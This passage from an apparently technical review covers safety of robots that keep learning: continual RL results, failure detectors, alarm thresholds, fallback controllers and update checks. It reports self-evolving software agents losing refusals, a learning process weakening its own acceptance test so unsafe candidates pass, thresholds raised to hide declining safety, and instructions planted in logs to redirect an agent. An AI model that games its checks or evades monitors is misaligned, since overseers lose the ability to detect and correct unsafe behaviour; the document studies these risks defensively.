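Methods that work on larger problems don't offer such guarantees. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues tested eight of these methods on three simulated robots, with five runs each. A two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant" had to run without exceeding a speed limit while losing and regaining legs. A robot arm had to close a tap, press a button and close a drawer without tipping a mug of coffee, and then repeat the sequence.

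The table gives results for the ant and the arm with four of the methods. Forgetting is the reward lost by the time the robot returns to a task, as a share of what it had gained by training on that task. The safety cost measures speeding for the ant and the tilt of the mug for the arm, so the two safety cost columns aren't comparable.

| Method | Ant: forgetting | Ant: safety cost | Arm: success | Arm: safety cost |
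|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard learning method | 0.022 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 0.008 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.303 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 0.051 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |

Adding EWC to PPO reduced the ant's forgetting but not its speeding. The safety cost was higher than with PPO alone, though runs varied so widely that the difference could be chance. EWC preserves whatever behaviour earned reward before, including speeding if that earned reward. An earlier study by the same group, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (2025), also found that PPO with EWC forgot less than Constrained Policy Optimization but heavily violated the safety limits.

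Coursey and colleagues tried to correct this by giving less protection to weights that mattered when the robot was violating the limit. On the ant, this version had a cost of 11,209, no better than ordinary EWC. Reducing the protection of unsafe behaviour isn't enough to remove it if the new training still rewards it.

Safe EWC therefore subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. This worked well on the cheetah, cutting the cost from PPO's 7,368 to 393. The reward fell from 2,079 to 1,631, which is partly unavoidable because the cheetah is rewarded for speed. On the arm, the cost also fell sharply, but success dropped to 14%. Forgetting on the arm was only 0.070, but it could not have been large when the robot rarely succeeded.

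The size of the penalty may explain part of this failure. A toppled mug counts for 90 points per time step, which the multiplier raises to a penalty of 450, whereas the cheetah's penalty for speeding is only 5. But two other methods that adjust the penalty automatically succeeded only 12% and 1% of the time on the arm, so a poorly chosen multiplier doesn't fully explain the conflict between safety and success.

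A safety test should also cover the period immediately after a task change, because a developer who tests only at the end of training would miss violations that occur then. With Constrained Policy Optimization, the arm's safety cost jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug was the same. The first jump might reflect inexperience with the button. A second jump, when the robot returned to the button later, is better evidence that it had forgotten how to avoid the mug.

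### A penalty on changing weights, tested on a real arm

*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines EWC with a learning method that limits safety costs, and tests the result on a real KUKA robot arm. The team first trained a policy in simulation while varying the stiffness and damping of the joints and adding noise to the robot's observations. They then measured each weight's importance across these conditions and continued training on the real arm.

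In the first task, the arm had to reach four targets without turning its joints past set limits. It practised on one target at a time, making 100 attempts at each. When training considered only the reward, the arm learned to move faster, overshot and hit the limits. With safety costs but no EWC, it adapted quickly to the current target but did worse on the others. Only training with both safety costs and EWC improved the total of reward and safety over all four targets compared with the original policy. Part of the safety gain came from moving more slowly or staying away from a target close to a joint limit, so improving safety again reduced performance.

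In the second task, the arm had to grasp a small box without hitting its stand. Success on the real arm rose from 20% to 60%, and the collisions recorded with the original policy did not recur. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there were only five training runs. The hazards were joint limits and a stand, and nobody has tested whether the method would preserve a response to a human hand.

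The varied simulation may help with rare responses, because EWC's measure of importance depends on how often a situation occurs. In the two-state example, if a hand appears in one attempt in 500, *a* gets about 1,100 times as much importance as *b*, the weight that responds to hands. If the developer measures importance in a simulation where half the attempts include a hand, the ratio falls to about 3. A developer who uses EWC should therefore include many examples of each hazard when measuring importance.

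The penalty slowed the arm's adaptation wherever the original policy performed badly. Josifovski and colleagues assume that real changes stay within the range varied in simulation, and their method can't detect when a change goes beyond it.

### When a robot needs to forget

Some behaviour should be removed. *VLA-Forget* (2026) describes a method for removing unwanted behaviour from a trained model. Its example is a robot that grasps a red cup when told to pick up a blue one. If the mug-packing robot has learned a grip that cracks mugs, a penalty for changing the old policy makes that grip harder to remove.

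Changes to the robot's body create a more serious problem. Suppose a technician remounts the arm, and backing away from the carton now swings the elbow into the worker beside the robot. The safe response is now to stop, but SafeAdapt's box would still guarantee that the robot backs away, because the list labels that action safe. The certificate would preserve this dangerous response until someone corrected the list and calculated a new box. Restoring the old policy would not help either, since it was trained for the old mounting.

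Zhou and colleagues recommend rechecking old safety labels against the robot's current dynamics and sensors. They also describe KnowBody, a system that suspends any rule that relies on an outdated estimate of the robot's body until the rule is revalidated. While a safety rule is suspended, the robot should stop or work under tighter limits.

These cases suggest that a rule against protected abilities getting worse shouldn't apply to particular movements or to every old test score. For example, an arm with a heavier gripper may have to move more slowly near people, so a rule that protected its old packing speed would reject the safer policy. The rule makes more sense for outcomes that protect people from injury, such as never pressing on a hand with more than a set force, because the robot can change how it meets the limit when its body changes.

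Old conditions may also return, as when a technician refits the original gripper. The developer can keep separate weights for each configuration so that new training doesn't overwrite old weights. Hu and colleagues tested such a method. Its design prevented forgetting, but also prevented learning on one task from helping with the next. The robot must also identify its current configuration correctly, because a policy that is safe with one gripper may be dangerous with another.

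A person outside the learning process should decide when a protected response is obsolete and approve its removal from the list. If the learning process could remove entries itself, it could pass the safety test by deleting the cases that the new policy fails. For each removal, that person should also record the physical change that justifies it and test the replacement response before the robot works near people again.

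## Failure detectors on a robot whose policy keeps changing

Training limits and acceptance tests keep many dangerous policies off the robot, but they can't cover every situation it will meet in use. A runtime monitor can raise an alarm during an attempt, but if the monitor is frozen while the policy is updated, none of its training data comes from the new policy.

### From internal features to a failure score

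*SAFE* (2025) presents a detector, also called SAFE, that reads a VLA's internal features, the long lists of numbers that the network's layers produce. It uses the list from the last layer, just before the model converts it into an action. In one of the tested models, these numbers fell into the same region whenever the robot was failing, whatever the task. In one rollout, they entered that region after the robot dropped a pot.

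A small network *g* reads the features *e* at each moment, and a function *σ* squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. The failure score is the running total:

*score at time t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))*

Training raises the scores of failed rollouts and lowers those of successful ones. Each rollout needs only one label, success or failure, so nobody has to mark when it went wrong. Another version of SAFE replaces the running total with a network that carries information forward from earlier steps. Both versions take less than a millisecond per step.

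### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns such a score into an alarm with a known limit on false alarms. Suppose the developer collects 99 successful rollouts and records the highest score in each. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these scores, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95.

The 99 peaks divide the scale into 100 intervals, and the peak of a new successful rollout is equally likely to fall into any of them. Five intervals lie above the 95th peak, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds however the scores are distributed, but the new rollout must come from the same source as the other 99, a condition called exchangeability.

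The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Nine out of ten calibration sets of 99 rollouts give a true rate between about 2% and 9%. Calibrating to a 5% limit requires at least 19 successful rollouts.

SAFE's threshold changes during the rollout, since a total that is normal after twenty seconds may be alarming after two. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compared this kind of threshold with a single conformal threshold and a fixed value of 0.5. The choice made little difference for one VLA, but the time-varying threshold gave clearly more stable results for another.

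The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A detector that produced random numbers would satisfy it, yet would sound the alarm on only 5% of failures. The developer needs labelled failures to measure the miss rate. Even if the detector catches all of 29 independent failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 9.8%.

### SAFE's results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

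*SAFE* reports how often a failure outscores a success, where 0.5 is chance. The version with the running total averaged 0.81 on tasks from its training and 0.78 on new ones across four simulated tests. The best competing method achieved 0.74 on new tasks.

The real tests used a Franka arm and 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. The detector scored 0.87 on familiar tasks but only 0.64 on new ones. With thresholds calibrated on familiar tasks, it also exceeded the false-alarm limit on new tasks in three of the five simulated and real tests. The policy's weights did not change between calibration and testing, so a change of task was enough to break the guarantee.

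Tests of failure detectors can also be too easy. In one common simulator, every failed rollout runs until the time limit, while successful ones end early. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) calculated that a detector using only elapsed time would catch every failure on one set of tasks, with about 10% false alarms. When scores were compared only up to the length of the shortest success, that detector did no better than chance. *SAFE* applies the same correction.

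### How an update undermines the alarm

An update breaks exchangeability, because it changes both the situations the robot meets and the policy's internal features.

Suppose that the mug-packing robot's successful rollouts have peak scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and its failed ones between 80 and 130. The threshold for a 5% limit is then 95. The table gives the effect of several changes:

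| Situation | Threshold | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 95 | 5% | 70% |
| All scores fall by 20 | 95 | 0% | 30% |
| All scores rise by 20 | 95 | 25% | 100% |
| Either shift, after recalibration | 75 or 115 | 5% | 70% |
| Failures now score the same as successes | 95 | 5% | 5% |

A fall in the scores is more dangerous than a rise, because staff will notice a robot that keeps stopping for no reason, but a drop in alarms looks like progress. Recalibration corrects both shifts, but it doesn't help if failures no longer score higher than successes, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores.

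Jadhav and colleagues found something close to this when they replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real SO-101 arms. The monitor learned from ten runs of one task, and on further runs of that task it scored failures higher than successes 62% of the time. This fell to 54% after the recordings switched to another task or policy version. The result is only indirect evidence about updates, because most of the switches changed both the task and the policy's weights. For one of the VLAs, the figure was a poor 58% both before and after the switch.

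A change of surroundings can do similar damage even when the policy isn't updated. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) kept the policy frozen while they added clutter, changed the lighting and reworded instructions. They then trained and calibrated SAFE on examples of such changes. On a real arm, this raised SAFE's F1 score, averaged over nine false-alarm limits, from 0.41 to 0.54 for one VLA and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that always answered "failure" would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, so even the improved SAFE did worse than that for the first VLA.

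### Recalibrating between releases

If the developer releases updates in batches, recalibration adds little work. An acceptance test with 300 clean trials also supplies 300 successful rollouts of the new policy, and the threshold for a 5% limit on false alarms is the 286th smallest of their peak scores. The developer still needs failed rollouts of the new policy, staged if necessary, to check how many the detector catches.

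The calibration set must include successful attempts that would have triggered the alarm. If the robot stops at every alarm and the developer recalibrates only on finished attempts, each round removes the highest-scoring 5% of successful attempts and lowers the threshold. After ten calibrations, 40% of attempts that would have succeeded would trigger the alarm. Wan and colleagues explain that, in general, rollouts selected by the detector's own scores no longer come from the same distribution as later ones.

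### Recalibrating while the robot works

A robot that updates its policy every few minutes leaves no time to collect a new calibration set. Online recalibration adjusts the threshold after each attempt instead. Jadhav and colleagues do this only after successes, because an alarm can be false only if the attempt would have succeeded. With scores limited to between 0 and 1, the rule is

*new threshold = old threshold + η × (a − α)*

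where *a* is 1 if the alarm sounded and 0 otherwise, *α* is the target false-alarm rate and *η* is the step size. They set *α* to 0.1 and *η* to 0.05. A false alarm then raises the threshold by 0.045, and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. The threshold stays level on average if one success in ten triggers the alarm.

The guarantee comes from adding up these steps. After *N* successes, of which *F* triggered false alarms,

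*last threshold − first threshold = η × (F − α·N)*

The threshold can't drift far. Above 1, no score can exceed it, so it comes down again, and below 0 every success pushes it up. The left-hand side is therefore never larger than 1 + *η* in either direction. Dividing by *η·N* shows that the observed false-alarm rate *F*/*N* differs from *α* by at most

*(1 + η) / (η·N)*

which is 21/*N* for these settings. After 1,000 successes the rate is within 2.1 percentage points of 10%. After 100 successes it could be anywhere from 0% to 31%.

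This guarantee holds however the policy changes, which makes it attractive for a learning robot, but it covers the average false-alarm rate over the whole record, not the rate under any particular policy. A robot that receives a new policy after every 100 successes could have a false-alarm rate of 20% under half of its policies and 0% under the rest, and still average 10%. In simulations by Jadhav and colleagues, the false-alarm rate was between 8% and 9% overall, but between 19% and 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. The guarantee also doesn't limit missed failures.

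The threshold must change only after successful attempts. When Jadhav and colleagues adjusted it after every attempt, each correctly detected failure raised the threshold, just as a false alarm would. On one set of simulated tasks, the share of failures flagged fell from 94% to 29%.

### Letting the monitor learn

Jadhav and colleagues also update part of the monitor, because moving the threshold can't restore the order of the scores. After each attempt, the system refits the monitor's last layer to the outcomes so far, with a penalty for moving away from the original layer, and keeps the hidden layers fixed. On the real recordings, the updated monitor gave failures higher scores than successes 66% of the time after a switch, compared with 54% for the frozen monitor and 61% for a monitor retrained from scratch with exact knowledge of when the switch happened.

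Before any switch, learning made the monitor worse, at 56% against 62% for the frozen one. In the first ten runs after a switch, both monitors were at 53%. By runs 21 to 30, the learning monitor had reached 71%, against 51% for the frozen one. A serious fault in a new policy may well appear in its first ten runs, so the robot needs other protection during that time, such as a lower speed limit or a person watching.

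This method needs the true outcome of every attempt. If the robot's own success detector supplies the outcomes, the monitor also learns from the detector's mistakes. Stopping the robot after an alarm hides whether the attempt would have succeeded. In the main experiments by Jadhav and colleagues, alarms never interrupted an attempt. On a working robot, the developer could let a random sample of low-risk attempts continue under supervision after an alarm.

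Wan and colleagues warn that conformal failure detection weakens if the policy trains against the detector, so the detector's score should not be part of the training reward.

### Detectors that read other signals

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces a monitor called Sentinel that combines two detectors. Many policies plan several actions ahead and make a new plan before finishing the old one. The first detector, STAC, samples a batch of plans each time and measures how much the overlapping parts have changed since the last batch. A robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right quickly accumulates a high score. The second detector is a vision-language model that watches the video and judges whether the robot is making progress, so it can catch a policy that consistently does the wrong thing.

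In simulated tests where most failures were of this steady kind, STAC alone caught 44% of failures and the combination caught 93%. On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. With only ten failures tested, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The STAC threshold for the chair came from ten successful rollouts, too few to support a false-alarm limit below about 9%. Agia and colleagues state that their approach gives no formal guarantee of detecting failures.

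FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) presented in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, learns only from successes. Its most reliable version trains a network to transform familiar observations into values that resemble random noise of a standard size. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce larger values, which raise the failure score. With the best version chosen for each task, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. When the researchers changed the real scenes, for example by using a towel of a new colour, thresholds set before the change sometimes flagged nearly every rollout, including the successes.

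FIPER also learns without failures. According to Wan and colleagues, it combines unfamiliarity in the policy's internal features with uncertainty about the planned actions.

Unfamiliarity is a poor warning sign on a robot that is supposed to discover better methods. If the mug-packing robot learns a new grip, FAIL-Detect may flag it whether it is better or worse than the old one. Similarly, real damage would have set off a detector of unfamiliar inputs on the F-15. Training may also lower a policy's action uncertainty in all its attempts, including the ones that fail, and a detector based on that uncertainty would then miss more failures if its threshold stayed the same.

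| Detector | What it reads | What it needs after an update |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | The policy's internal features | Labelled successes and failures to check or retrain the network, then a new threshold |
| Sentinel: action consistency | Changes between overlapping plans | A new threshold from recent successes |
| Sentinel: task progress | Video, the instruction and the elapsed time | A check on labelled videos of the new behaviour, and a new time limit if the robot's pace has changed |
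| FAIL-Detect | Unfamiliar observations, and in some versions planned actions | Retraining on recent successes, then a new threshold |
| FIPER | Unfamiliar internal features and action uncertainty | A new reference set of successes, then new thresholds |

The progress check depends least on the policy, so policy updates should degrade it least. It is also the slowest. GPT-4o, one of the models that Agia and colleagues used, took 14 seconds on average to answer.

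### A fleet that relaxes its thresholds

Sirius-Fleet, a 2024 system for supervising a fleet of robots, updates its monitors along with its policies. Xu and colleagues describe a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe next, a classifier that checks whether those predictions indicate failure, and a detector that flags unfamiliar observations. When an alarm sounds, a person takes over. Between rounds, the system retrains both the policy and its failure predictors on these interventions. According to Wan and colleagues, it also relaxes the alarm thresholds as the policies improve.

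Raising the alarm threshold as the policy improves makes sense because a better policy can handle situations that used to need help, and unnecessary calls waste the supervisors' time. But the number of alarms then depends on both the policy and the threshold, so a fall in alarms is no longer evidence of improvement. Zhou and colleagues warn that raising thresholds merely to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety.

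Suppose a fleet with the scores from the earlier example makes 1,000 attempts a day, 40 of which fail. With the threshold at 95, the monitor flags 28 failures and 48 successes, and misses 12 failures. If some months later 80 attempts fail each day and someone has raised the threshold to 115, the monitor flags 24 failures and no successes, and misses 56 failures. Alarms have fallen from 76 to 24 a day, although failures have doubled.

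The developer can detect this by also counting how many attempts would have exceeded the old threshold. In the example, that count rises from 76 to 102. This comparison fails if the update has shifted the scores, so a person should also inspect a random sample of attempts that raised no alarm. In a sample of 100, they would expect to find about one failure at first and about six later. Before raising a threshold, the developer should use labelled failures from the new policy to check that the monitor still catches as large a share of them as before.

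### The switch to a fallback controller

An alarm prevents harm only if it changes what the robot does next. In the Simplex arrangement, a complex controller, such as a learned policy, normally moves the robot. A monitor checks the state of the robot and its surroundings, and a switching rule transfers control to a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified when continuing could be unsafe. Zhou and colleagues name Neural Simplex as one system that combines a switching rule with backup control. Neural Simplex also retrains the learned controller after it proposes unsafe actions and can return control to it once the danger has passed.

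This arrangement suits a changing policy because the switching rule checks whether the fallback could still keep the robot safe after the proposed action. The rule doesn't have to predict whether the policy will succeed, so it stays valid when the policy changes, provided that the robot's body, sensors and fallback stay the same. SAFE's score depends on the policy, so it is better suited to stopping a wasted attempt or calling for help, while a rule based on distance and speed protects people.

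### Response delay and the point of no return

The switch must happen early enough for the fallback to work. For a robot arm approaching a hand,

*stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)*

An arm moving at 0.8 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs 16 cm to stop if braking starts after a 0.1-second delay, and 48 cm if the delay is half a second. Policy calls are half a second apart in the simulations by Jadhav and colleagues, so a monitor that runs once per call can add a delay of that size. If an update makes the arm move at 1.2 m/s, the stopping distance with a half-second delay grows to 78 cm. A switching distance set for the old policy would be too short, unless the switching rule accounts for the current speed or separate software caps the speed.

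A monitor can raise the alarm before an attempt ends but too late to prevent the failure. On the main set of simulated tasks, the learning monitor by Jadhav and colleagues flagged 48% of failures before the fastest successful attempt at the same task would have finished, compared with 39% for the frozen one. They point out that flagging a failure by then doesn't mean it was still avoidable. For example, the robot may already have dropped a mug over a concrete floor.

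Some methods identify states from which no available action can prevent a failure. Wan and colleagues describe a filter that does this with a learned model of the world and overrides the policy before the robot enters such a state. The filter's accuracy depends on the learned model, which needs to be checked again after the robot or its surroundings change.

Other methods build the fallback into every movement. In reachability-based trajectory design, also described by Wan and colleagues, each planned movement ends with the robot braking to a stop. The robot starts a new movement only if the entire movement, including the stop, avoids every obstacle. If no candidate passes, the robot finishes the last approved movement and stops. Thumm and Althoff applied a similar idea to a simulated arm that learned beside a person, using recorded human movements. The safety layer permitted an action only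 if the arm could still stop before the person could enter its range.

Stopping isn't always safe. A humanoid that freezes mid-step may fall, and an arm that stops while tilting a kettle keeps pouring. After an update, the fallback may also have to take over in situations it wasn't designed for. For example, a new policy may hold mugs by the handle, while the fallback's slow retreat assumes a grip around the body. Zhou and colleagues therefore call for joint checks of detection errors, response delays and the feasibility of recovery whenever the policy, monitor or fallback changes.

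### Recording what the policy proposed

A fallback controller, like a safety filter, can hide an unsafe policy unless the robot's log records proposed and executed actions separately. Suppose the success rate stays at 96% over five updates, while the share of attempts in which the fallback takes over rises from 2% to 12%. A log of only executed actions and outcomes would not reveal that rise.

With separate records, the developer can also mark an unsafe proposal as an error in training and exclude the rescued attempt from the successes used for calibration. The log should record when the alarm sounded, when the fallback took control and when the arm began to slow, so that the developer can measure the response delay after each update instead of assuming it.

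## Measuring change across a series of updates

Logs of proposed actions, alarms and stops are more useful when sorted by policy version, because developers can see a slow decline only by comparing many versions. Two surveys from 2026 propose testing the safety of the whole series of updates. Nguyen and colleagues propose checks and measures for humanoids that keep learning. Zhou and colleagues ask who should judge a robot that can also change the way it learns. Both groups based their frameworks on other people's experiments, and neither has built or tested a robot that follows its whole framework.

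### Software agents that became less safe

The clearest evidence that safety can decline as a system updates itself comes from software agents. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended harmful behaviour. They looked for it in an agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow.

Safety declined in two experiments that involved no attacker. In one, language models wrote their own coding problems and trained on them for 200 steps. The researchers tested the models with harmful requests every ten steps, and the share of safe responses trended downwards throughout. In the other, a coding agent's weights stayed fixed, but the agent wrote down lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming work and consulted them later. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

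Later studies support the same conclusion. *SEABench* (2026) counted 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts by agents that had modified themselves, and 833 in the same number of attempts by agents that had not. The effect was mixed, since 514 test cases failed only with self-modification and 242 failed only without it. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents in a simulated household every 20 steps. Soon after the agents began to learn, attacks on them succeeded more often, and no agent returned to its original level of safety.

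These findings apply to a robot to the extent that it has the same parts as the software agents studied. A language model that plans a robot's tasks, or a coding agent like the one in ENPIRE, has a memory and tools that could change in the same way. The policy that moves an arm usually has no trained refusals to lose, and the nearest equivalent would be losing the learned behavior of backing away from a person's hand. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), the evidence of declining safety comes from text and code, apart from one agent that operated a computer through its screen. The software studies are a good reason to measure a robot's safety after every update, but they don't show how fast that safety would decline.

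Nguyen and colleagues add a fifth source of decline, the robot's body, which software agents don't have. If a joint wears but the robot's model of itself stays the same, every simulated check that relies on that model becomes less accurate.

### Checks before an update takes effect

Nguyen and colleagues require a proposed update to pass four checks. The checks that take little compute run early, so that a clearly bad update never reaches the simulator.

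The system limits how much each update can change the robot, so that people can detect and reverse a mistake. The limit is smaller when the robot is uncertain. After a technician fits a new gripper, for example, the system would allow only small corrections to grasping, check them after a few attempts, and allow larger ones as the robot gains experience.

A simulated trial tests a candidate update in a physics simulator or a learned model of the world before the update runs on the robot. The result is less reliable if the simulator or model is inaccurate.

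**No loss of protected abilities.** The update must not worsen any measure on a list of safety-critical ones.

**Fit with human intent.** This check matters most when the robot writes its own rewards, because people may never have read them. If the mug-packing robot rewarded itself for cartons per hour, a person reading the reward code would notice that it didn't mention hands. A similar change in a network's weights would be much harder to find.

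People keep the power to pause learning, return the robot to a known good state, and block updates to some components, such as a validated walking controller. This human control is the only one of these protections that remains available after an update has taken effect. Nguyen and colleagues also want a physical safeguard in case everything else fails. Their example is SafeFall, which predicts when a humanoid can no longer avoid falling and moves its body to protect the vulnerable parts.

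Small permitted changes can still add up. If each of ten updates makes the arm approach the carton 5% faster, it ends up approaching 63% faster, so the developer should also compare each candidate with a fixed reference version.

### Four measures for a log of updates

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a test of one version can't show how well a robot copes with change, and that a fixed benchmark may flatter a robot that chooses its own tasks and avoids the ones it fails. They propose four measures that cover the whole series:

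*adaptation rate = 1 ÷ (number of updates until performance has recovered from a change)*

*forgetting rate = average over mastered skills of (best result so far − current result)*

*cost of adapting = sum of (performance before the change − performance now), from the change until recovery*

*safety-regression rate = versions that break a protected limit ÷ all versions*

The developer chooses what counts as recovery, for instance 95% of the earlier performance.

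Here is an invented log for the mug-packing robot. The supplier switches to a more slippery glaze just as the second update takes effect. The protected limit requires the robot to back away in at least 99% of staged tests with a dummy hand.

| Update | Mugs packed | Bowls packed | Backs away from hand | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 92% | 100% | yes |
| 2 (new glaze) | 60% | 92% | 100% | yes |
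| 3 | 72% | 90% | 100% | yes |
| 4 | 82% | 84% | 96% | no |
| 5 | 88% | 80% | 96% | no |
| 6 | 91% | 80% | 100% | yes |

The robot has recovered when it packs at least 0.95 × 90% = 85.5% of the mugs, which it first does after update 5. That is three updates after the change, so the adaptation rate is 1/3. The shortfalls from its old success rate add up to 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.58. If the robot handles 1,000 mugs between updates, it packs 580 fewer than it would have at the old rate.

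The forgetting rate covers the two mastered skills, bowl packing and backing away from hands. After update 6, the robot is 12 points below its best on the first and level with its best on the second, so the forgetting rate, averaged over the two skills, is 0.06. Two of the six versions broke the limit, so the safety-regression rate is 1/3. A test of the sixth version alone would show that the robot packs mugs well and always backs away, but it would miss the two earlier versions that sometimes failed to back away.

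The forgetting rate can hide a serious loss because it is an average. If the robot had mastered 20 skills and completely lost one of them, its response to hands, the rate would be only 0.05. The rate also compares the current result with the best of several noisy ones, so a robot whose true success rate stays at 90%, tested with 100 trials after each of six updates, will appear to have lost almost 4 percentage points. The safety-regression rate counts versions but ignores how long each was in use and how badly it failed. A developer should report every protected ability separately, as well as the hours each unsafe version spent at work.

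A robot may also recover slowly because the change was hard rather than because it learns badly. Nguyen and colleagues say the measures need a way to distinguish these causes. One way would be to expose a second robot with a different learning method to the same glaze.

### Who judges the acceptance test

Much of the evidence in such a log comes from an acceptance test, and some robots may eventually be able to change that test. Zhou and colleagues define "Physical Recursive Self-Improvement" as a robot's use of physical experience to improve both its performance and its own learning process, so that later rounds of learning work better. They found no system that does this yet, but because one may be possible, they distinguish between two evaluators that are easy to confuse.

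The acceptance test is part of the learning process and determines which candidates to keep in every round. The independent evaluator, which is outside that process, scores each finished version and assesses any change to the acceptance test. If the acceptance test were used to assess its own revisions, a revision could pass without being any better at detecting bad updates.

Suppose the learning process produces 100 candidates, 30 of them unsafe. The original test accepts 56 of the safe candidates and 3 of the unsafe ones. The learning process then revises the test so that fewer candidates fail, perhaps by dropping the staged hands because they have nothing to do with packing. The revised test accepts 68 safe candidates and 18 unsafe ones.

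| | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates accepted | 59 | 86 |
| Unsafe among those accepted | 3 (5%) | 18 (21%) |

By the system's own measures, learning has sped up and every accepted policy has passed. The difference shows up only in a test that still includes the staged hands. Zhou and colleagues would compare the policies that each version of the test accepts, using the same outside tasks and scoring rule for both. They would also set the safety criteria for accepting a revised test before the comparison starts.

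The separation can fail in less obvious ways. If one learned model both proposes actions and judges their safety, a single error affects both. If the records leave out human interventions, a robot that people kept rescuing appears safe on its own. Zhou and colleagues warn that text in logs or other outside material can contain instructions that redirect an AI agent, so reading such text must never give the agent permission to change the safety rules or disable the stop mechanism. This is a practical concern for a system like ENPIRE, whose coding agent has unrestricted internet access.

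Like the reused test sets discussed earlier, an outside evaluator becomes less reliable with repeated use, so results that have influenced which candidates are kept can't also serve as the final evidence.

### Which evidence a change makes out of date

Repeating every safety test after every update is often impractical, so Zhou and colleagues suggest identifying which assumptions a change has broken and running new trials on those. The table adapts their list, which is their own synthesis of the literature, to the mug-packing robot.

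| What changed | Example | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | Retraining on last week's attempts | Safety violations under old and current conditions, including those during practice |
| The site | A move to another warehouse | Whether earlier tests cover the new conditions, and whether the policy's inputs and actions still mean the same there |
| The body or control software | A new gripper | Sensor errors, actuator limits, control timing and the state at each handover between controllers |
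| The monitor or fallback controller | A retrained failure detector | Validity of its input signals, missed hazards, response delay and whether recovery is still possible |
| The learning process | A revised acceptance test | The practice trials it chooses, the policies it goes on to produce, and whether the protected rules are intact |

For example, retraining the policy can make a monitor's alarm threshold out of date while leaving the arm's measured braking distance valid. Worn brakes invalidate the braking distance even without an update. The method requires a written record of what each piece of evidence assumes, which few developers of research robots currently keep.

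### Comparing old and new actions on the same recordings

A developer can see some of what an update changed before the new policy moves anything. Both policies receive the same stored camera images and joint readings, and the developer measures how far their actions differ:

*action divergence = average of |new action − old action| over the recordings*

In an example set of 1,000 recorded moments from the packing line, two show a hand in the carton. The action is the arm's speed towards the carton. Candidate A's speed is 1 cm/s higher than the old policy's in every case. Candidate B is identical to the old policy in the 998 cases without a hand, but in the other two it advances at 30 cm/s where the old policy retreats at 20 cm/s.

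| Recordings | Number | Change under A | Change under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carton clear | 998 | 1 cm/s | 0 cm/s |
| Hand in carton | 2 | 1 cm/s | 50 cm/s |
| Average | 1,000 | 1.0 cm/s | 0.1 cm/s |

Measured by the average, the dangerous candidate has changed a tenth as much as the harmless one. The developer should therefore report the largest differences and a separate figure for each kind of hazard, and the set should include far more examples with hands than ordinary work would supply. The direction of a change also matters, because retreating 50 cm/s faster poses a different risk from advancing 50 cm/s faster.

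Many policies choose actions partly at random, so two runs of the same policy also differ. Running the old policy twice on the recordings gives a baseline for judging the new one. A large change may still be safe, such as passing a box on the left instead of the right, so flagged cases need review by a person or testing in simulation.

Comparing the old and new policies' actions on recorded images covers only situations the old policy reached. A shift of 0.3 mm per action looks negligible in each recording, but over 40 actions it moves the gripper 12 mm, perhaps into the carton's wall. From then on, the new policy receives images that aren't in the recordings. Action divergence is good at finding changes that should be tested, but it can't replace the testing.

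### Fixed safety tasks, interventions and near misses

The developer should also put every version through the same physical safety tasks, such as a dummy hand entering from either side, a slipping mug and a covered camera. The results should include distances and forces as well as whether each version passed. If five successive versions stop 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4 cm from the hand, all of them meet a 3 cm minimum, but the trend suggests that the next one won't. When the developer adds new tasks, Zhou and colleagues recommend either testing the earlier versions on them too or keeping an unchanged core of tasks for comparison. Otherwise, a change in the score may come from the new tasks rather than from a change in the robot.

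Staged tasks cover only the hazards someone thought of, so the developer also needs records from ordinary work. Near misses are useful to record because they are more common than injuries. The developer has to define a near miss beforehand, for example as a hand within 10 cm of an arm moving faster than 25 cm/s, and compare the count with the number of opportunities for one. Suppose people reach into the cartons 200 times under version 7, with 12 near misses, and 60 times under version 8, with 9. The number of near misses has fallen, but the rate per reach has risen from 6% to 15%. Chance could have contributed to a rise based on such small counts, but the rise still justifies pausing the update while someone looks at the recordings.

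A busy season or a new group of workers could produce the same rise. In a fleet, the developer can separate these causes by updating only some of the robots. Gao and colleagues describe comparing them with robots still on the previous release over the same period. This doesn't work for robots that change policy every few minutes, because no version runs long enough to collect a meaningful count.

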